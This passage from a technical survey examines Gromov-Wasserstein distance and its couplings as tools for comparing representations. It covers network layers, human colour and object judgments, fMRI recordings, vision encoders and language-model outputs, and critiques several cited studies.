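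3. On new texts, run the network up to block i, apply the fitted map in place of blocks i + 1 to j, and run the remaining blocks without retraining.
4. Measure how much the output probabilities and the accuracy or perplexity change.

The map in step 2 should be fitted to match activations directly rather than trained on the task. Balogh and Jelasity compare these two methods in *How Not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* and warn against training on the task, which is the usual method. A map trained that way can improve the final answers without reproducing the missing activations.

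Comparisons should use pairs of blocks that are equally far apart, because both GW distance and damage to the output tend to grow with separation. A 12-block network has only 10 pairs that are two blocks apart, and a 32-block network has 30, so several networks and training seeds would be necessary. GW should predict the damage better than depth alone, CKA, or cosine similarity.

The most important comparison is with the fixed-correspondence mismatch, which matches each input to itself, whereas GW can match it to other inputs. The most informative layer pairs have a small GW distance but a large fixed-correspondence mismatch. If a rigid map can replace the blocks between two such layers without badly degrading the model's output, the GW distance reflects a similarity that the simpler measure doesn't capture. If the output does degrade badly, reassigning inputs has hidden a real difference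 between the layers.

BERT is also small enough for an exhaustive removal test, because there are only 495 ways to remove four of its 12 blocks and each requires only a run over the test texts. Researchers could use each similarity measure to choose four blocks to remove in advance, then see where those choices rank among all 495. A difficult task would suit this test better than Yelp, where too many choices may do equally well after retraining.

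Removing a block shows whether a network needs it, but identifying the function it computes requires a more specific change. The arithmetic network Model L is suitable because its intermediate results are known. For a = 40 and b = 30, the first sum c₁ is 11 and the final answer is 6. Changing c₁ to 12 while keeping b at 30 would make the second sum 11 and the answer 7.

A researcher could make this change at the output of block 1 by adding the average activation for inputs with c₁ = 12 minus the average for those with c₁ = 11. If block 1 passes c₁ on in this form, the answer should change from 6 to 7. The same kind of edit at the output of block 2 should have little effect, because block 3 needs only c₂ and b. The GW map groups these two outputs together, so different responses to the edit would show directly that the group contains more than one function.

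## Comparisons between models, human judgments and brains

Layers of one network process the same inputs, and successive blocks may even share coordinates, but a network and a person share none. The network produces vectors of perhaps 2,560 numbers, while the person may supply only ratings of how alike two objects look. GW can still compare them because it needs only a distance matrix for each, which researchers can build from either kind of data.

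Sometimes the matching of items is also in doubt. Two people may both call a patch "red", but that colour may relate to other colours differently for each of them. RSA and CKA assume that the matching is known. *Unsupervised Alignment in Neuroscience*, which introduces a GW toolbox, gives this as a reason to use the GW coupling to infer the matching.

### The distance and the coupling

A GW program returns a distance and the coupling that produced it. If the researcher knows the true matching but withholds it from the program, the coupling can be tested as a prediction of that matching. The usual score is the matching rate, which is the percentage of items in one system whose weight goes mostly to their true match in the other. A random one-to-one matching gets one item right on average, however many items there are, so chance is 1.08% for 93 items and 0.05% for 1,854.

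The distance and the matching rate can disagree completely. Suppose two systems contain the same six objects at these distances:

| Pair | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| dog–cat | 2 | 3 |
| dog–cow | 3 | 4 |
| cat–cow | 4 | 2 |
| car–van | 3 | 4 |
| car–bus | 4 | 5 |
| van–bus | 5 | 3 |
| any animal–any vehicle | 12 | 12 |

The GW distance is zero because systems A and B contain the same two triangles, the same distance apart. But the only coupling that gives this distance links A's dog to B's cat, A's cat to B's cow and A's cow to B's dog, and it shuffles the vehicles in the same way. The matching rate is therefore 0%, although the coupling matches animals with animals and vehicles with vehicles. RSA, calculated here as a Pearson correlation, is 0.98. Conversely, when one system is an enlarged copy of the other, the distance is above zero but the coupling is correct.

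*Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar gap between RSA and the matching rate in real data. In the study, 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 with red-green colour blindness rated the differences between pairs of 93 colours. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rated the same pairs from the colours' numerical codes. The researchers also took distances from two standard colour models, RGB and LAB. They rescaled every matrix to run from 0 to 1, ran an entropic solver 500 times per comparison and kept the coupling with the lowest distance.

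| Compared with people with typical colour vision | RSA | Colours matched correctly, out of 93 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 85 |
| LAB | 0.71 | 4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11 |
| RGB | 0.60 | 5 |
| People with red-green colour blindness | 0.57 | 7 |

GPT-4 and LAB have similar RSA scores but very different matching rates. GPT-4 has 85 correct matches, so its ratings must agree with people's in fine detail. This agreement is between answers rather than activations, and Kawakita and colleagues note that GPT-4's internal representation of colour might still differ from the human one.

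A low matching rate is harder to interpret because hues form a circle, which fits onto itself almost as well when rotated. A small distortion could therefore make a wrong matching fit slightly better than the right one, and nearly every hue would be mismatched.

### Objects and categories

In *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences*, Takahashi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) applied the same method to 1,854 everyday objects. The human data came from 4.7 million trials in which people saw three pictures and picked the odd one out. The researchers used these choices to fit a vector to each object, then compared the distances between the vectors with cosine distances in the final layers of 27 image networks. Some networks had learned from labelled images, some from images alone (self-supervised learning), and some by matching images with captions (CLIP). Three had random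 weights.

They calculated a matching rate for single objects and a category matching rate, which counts a match as correct if both objects belong to the same category. There were 20 categories, such as animals and tools. The table gives results for the lowest-distance coupling out of 500 runs.

| Training | RSA | Objects matched | Categories matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images with captions (CLIP) | about 0.5 | about 20% in the best networks | about 50% in the best networks |
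| Images alone, then labels | about 0.45 | about 10% in the best networks | above 40% in the best networks |
| Labelled images | about 0.4 | about 10% in the best networks | above 40% in the best networks |
| Images alone | about 0.4 | chance | chance (about 15%) |

The RSA column leaves out two networks trained to fill in masked parts of images, which scored lower. Among the other networks, RSA scores barely differ between kinds of training, while matching rates differ clearly. One CLIP network matched 26.2% of the objects, or about 486, compared with one expected by chance. Takahashi and colleagues conclude that language helps a network learn the finer structure of human object similarity. They also point out that the odd-one-out task may favour networks trained with language, since it encourages people to judge by meaning, and that they couldn't control for architecture or training data.

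They attribute RSA's weakness to its fixed correspondence, but the six-object example suggests another cause. RSA is high there because nine of the 15 pairs contain an animal and a vehicle, and the distances for those pairs dominate the correlation. If we use only pairs from the same category, RSA falls from 0.98 to −0.09. A fixed correspondence can therefore detect fine differences too, and it needs no search. It would be useful to know whether RSA within categories also separates the CLIP networks from the rest.

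The lowest-distance coupling can also miss similarities that exist. Most networks trained with captions or labels had matching rates near chance by that coupling, but another coupling among their 500 runs matched around 10% of objects. Choosing that coupling requires the true labels, so the test is no longer blind, but the result shows that a lower distance need not mean a better matching. The search may have failed, or a wrong matching may fit better than the true one. If the true matching has a lower mismatch than any coupling the solver found, the search failed.

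For self-supervised networks, the best coupling in any run matched 27 objects (1.46%), while the best of 500 random matchings would typically match about five. The paper nevertheless treats this result as chance. Ordinary clustering showed that self-supervised networks trained to tell images apart group objects into human categories about as well as supervised ones do, but GW's lowest-distance couplings did not reveal this similarity. GW may match the wrong categories when two systems contain the same categories but arrange them differently relative to one another.

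### Language model layers and brain recordings

Parra (2025), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, used the Gromov-Wasserstein distance instead of the coupling. Six adults read 243 sentences during fMRI, which measures changes in blood oxygen that accompany brain activity. Parra selected the most reliable tenth of the recorded locations in language-related regions. Parra then divided each matrix of distances between sentences by its mean and compared each person's matrix with the one from every layer of OPT-2.7B, a 32-layer language model.

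The GW distance fell steadily with depth, while CKA rose and peaked between 0.61 and 0.87 in the final layers. Parra then set the model's positional encodings to zero, removing the signals that mark each token's position in the text. The GW distance spiked in the middle layers, and CKA dropped to between 0.25 and 0.37 around layers 20 to 25 in most participants.

Parra overstates the GW result by treating it as independent proof that the model and the brain represent language similarly. A falling distance shows that the two sets of sentence representations become more alike in overall shape, which could happen even if the coupling matched every sentence to the wrong one. The evidence that the same sentences are arranged alike comes from CKA. When Parra put both measures into one regression, only CKA had a statistically significant coefficient (p = 0.1 for GW). Reporting how many sentences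 the coupling matched correctly would have made the GW result much more informative. With 243 sentences, a random matching gets one right on average, so even 20 correct matches would be strong evidence.

The result of the positional test also has more than one possible explanation. OPT-2.7B was trained with positional encodings, so removing them may damage the model. Parra also averaged each sentence's activations over its tokens, and the average positional encoding depends on sentence length. If brain responses also vary with sentence length, removing the encodings would reduce the similarity for reasons mostly unrelated to grammar. Models trained on protein sequences predicted the brain recordings far worse than language models did, but Parra made that comparison with regression scores, not GW distance. Computing the same GW curves for a protein model or an untrained OPT would show how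 much of the fall in distance is specific to language.

### Predicting which models combine well

*Rethinking Model Selection in VLM Through the Lens of Gromov-Wasserstein Distance* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether GW can predict a practical outcome. A vision-language model joins a vision encoder, which turns images into vectors, to a language model. Developers first train a small network, the projector, to translate between the two, and then train all the parts together. One such run takes about 68 GPU-hours, so a way to choose the encoder with much less computation would be valuable.

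The researchers trained more than 60 vision-language models, using 18 encoders and two language models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each encoder they calculated the GW distance between 1,000 images and their captions, which takes about a minute. They measured angles between vectors, rescaled the distances to a common median and used absolute instead of squared differences. The table shows the absolute correlation between each measure and average performance on nine benchmarks, for 14 encoders combined with Qwen.

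| Measure | Pearson | Spearman | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder's own classification accuracy | 0.46 | 0.39 | 21% |
| RSA | 0.48 | 0.43 | 23% |
| Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.2% |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap | 0.61 | 0.18 | 37% |
| GW | 0.66 | 0.53 | 43% |

Contrary to expectation, encoders with more nearest-neighbour overlap tended to do worse. Selecting by GW distance identified the best encoder in all six tests, compared with three for accuracy, one for CCA and none for RSA. Among large encoders combined with Qwen, the encoder selected by GW averaged 66.4 on the benchmarks, while the one selected by RSA averaged 62.9 and the worst averaged 60.2.

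This is the best evidence that a GW distance can predict something useful about two systems, but the sample is small. With 14 encoders, the 95% confidence interval for GW's correlation of 0.66 runs from about 0.19 to 0.88, and RSA's 0.48 is well within that range. The six tests also aren't fully independent, because the encoders rank similarly whichever language model they are paired with. In the four tests with the original training data, the winner was always one of Google's SigLIP encoders, so the rule "choose SigLIP" would have done equally well.

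Li and colleagues also prove a theorem that connects GW to how easily a projector can translate between the two spaces. Let L be the most by which the best possible projector stretches any distance. A large L means an abrupt function, which is harder to learn. They show that

$$L \le 1 + \frac{2\rho + \mathrm{GW}_\infty}{r}.$$

Here r is the smallest distance between two different images, and GW∞ is a version of the GW distance that uses the largest mismatch between linked pairs instead of the average. ρ is the projector's worst error, measured between its output for an image and the caption that the GW coupling assigns to that image.

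The usefulness of the bound therefore depends on the coupling. Suppose r is 0.1 and GW∞ is 0.05. If the coupling assigns the right captions and the projector reproduces them exactly, ρ is zero and L is at most 1.5. If the coupling assigns wrong captions and ρ rises to 0.5, the bound on L rises to 11.5, although the GW distance hasn't changed. The researchers knew the right caption for every image, but they don't report how often the coupling assigned it, which would have shown which case was closer to reality.

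They argue that the free coupling is an advantage because an image and its caption often contain different information, so a strict pairing may be misleading. Their comparison with RSA can't test this, since RSA and GW differ in their formulas as well as their matching. A fairer baseline would use the same angles, scaling and absolute differences as GW but keep each image with its own caption. Even then, a good prediction would show only that two systems are easy to connect, and such systems may still compute different functions.

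### Comparing what models write

Qiao, Ding and Fan (2026), in *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models*, compared models' outputs instead of their activations. They gave 10,000 prompts to 32 language models from six families, including GPT, Claude and Llama, and used one text encoder to turn each response into a vector. Their main measure is the distance between two models' responses to the same prompt, averaged over all prompts. They also used 256 of the prompts to calculate squared GW distances between models, based on the cosine distances between each model's own responses.

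All the responses share the encoder's coordinates and the prompts are matched, so neither of the usual reasons for using GW applies here. This makes the study a good check on GW. The prompt-matched distance measures functional similarity in the plainest sense, the similarity of outputs, and can be compared with GW computed without the information about which response answers which prompt.

The rank correlation between GW distance and the prompt-matched distance was 0.77 over the 496 pairs of models. The nearest neighbour was in the same family for 21 of the 32 models under the prompt-matched distance and 14 under GW, compared with about five expected by chance. GW paired some recent models across companies, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro with Qwen3.7-Max. Both measures showed models from different families becoming more alike over time.

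GW thus recovers much of the ordering but loses part of the resemblance between models of the same family. Some of the loss may come from using 256 prompts instead of 10,000. Recalculating the prompt-matched distance on the same 256 prompts would show how much. Two outliers, GPT-2 and Qwen-2.5-72B, appear in 12% of the pairs and may account for part of the correlation. The prompts also create a common shape across models, since they range from programming problems to trivia questions, and programs differ from short answers whichever model writes them.

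GW can also miss disagreement, because two models that give opposite answers to every yes-or-no question can produce responses with the same overall shape. Qiao and colleagues therefore use GW as a check on their main results and warn against treating its pairings as comparisons of capability.

They also decline to call their version of GW a metric, because cosine distances can break the triangle inequality. For vectors at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, the two shorter distances are 0.29 each, which add up to less than the longest distance, 1. The square roots of their GW values still satisfy the triangle inequality between models, however, because Peyré's proof by chaining couplings never uses the inequality within a set.

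### Checking the coupling between layers of one network

Within one network, each input's true match is known, so a researcher could calculate a matching rate for every pair of layers. This would take almost no extra computation, because the solver has already produced the couplings. In the GW pilot in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, for example, the rates would show whether the solver also matched the right passages between layers with a small GW distance.

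A high matching rate would be strong evidence that two layers arrange the inputs alike in detail, but it wouldn't prove that they have the same function. In *Unsupervised alignment reveals structural commonalities and differences in neural representations*, Takeda, Abe and colleagues (2025) used GW on responses to natural scenes in mice and humans. They could align both the same area in different individuals and different higher-order visual areas. Two areas or layers can arrange inputs the same way but use that arrangement differently. The matching rate also ignores rotations, as the distance does.

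A low matching rate may mean that the network has rearranged the inputs, that the shape is nearly symmetric, or that the search failed. Comparing the mismatch of the true matching with that of the matching found again helps to identify a failed search. The search should not start from the true matching, because it may stay there and give a matching rate of 100% whatever the layers contain.

Low rates are also normal when a layer gathers its inputs into tight groups. Suppose a late block of BERT puts 300 reviews into two groups, positive and negative, with almost no variation inside each. Even if the coupling matches the groups correctly, the reviews within each group are nearly interchangeable, so it will match about two of the 300 correctly. The category matching rate is more informative here, but if the groups are equally large and equally spread, GW may swap them, so the rate could be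 either 100% or 0%.

For most questions about one network, keeping the known matching between stimuli from the start is simpler. Optimal transport allows this, and *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport* (Shah and Khosla, 2025) uses it to match neurons and layers between systems while keeping every stimulus paired with itself.

The coupling could still rescue some existing GW results, such as the search for c₁, the first sum in the arithmetic network Model L. The distance alone can't distinguish c₁ from the input a, because both take 59 values equally often, but the coupling can. Suppose a layer holds only c₁. If the target is one-hot c₁, the coupling may mismatch the values, for example by sending every input with c₁ = 3 to the value 40, but inputs with the same c₁ will stay together. If the target is a instead, the distance will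 be the same, but the coupling will scatter inputs with the same a across all 59 values. In Model L, block 1 also has to pass on b, so the coupling might group the inputs by b. The same check would reveal that, because inputs with the same c₁ would no longer stay together.
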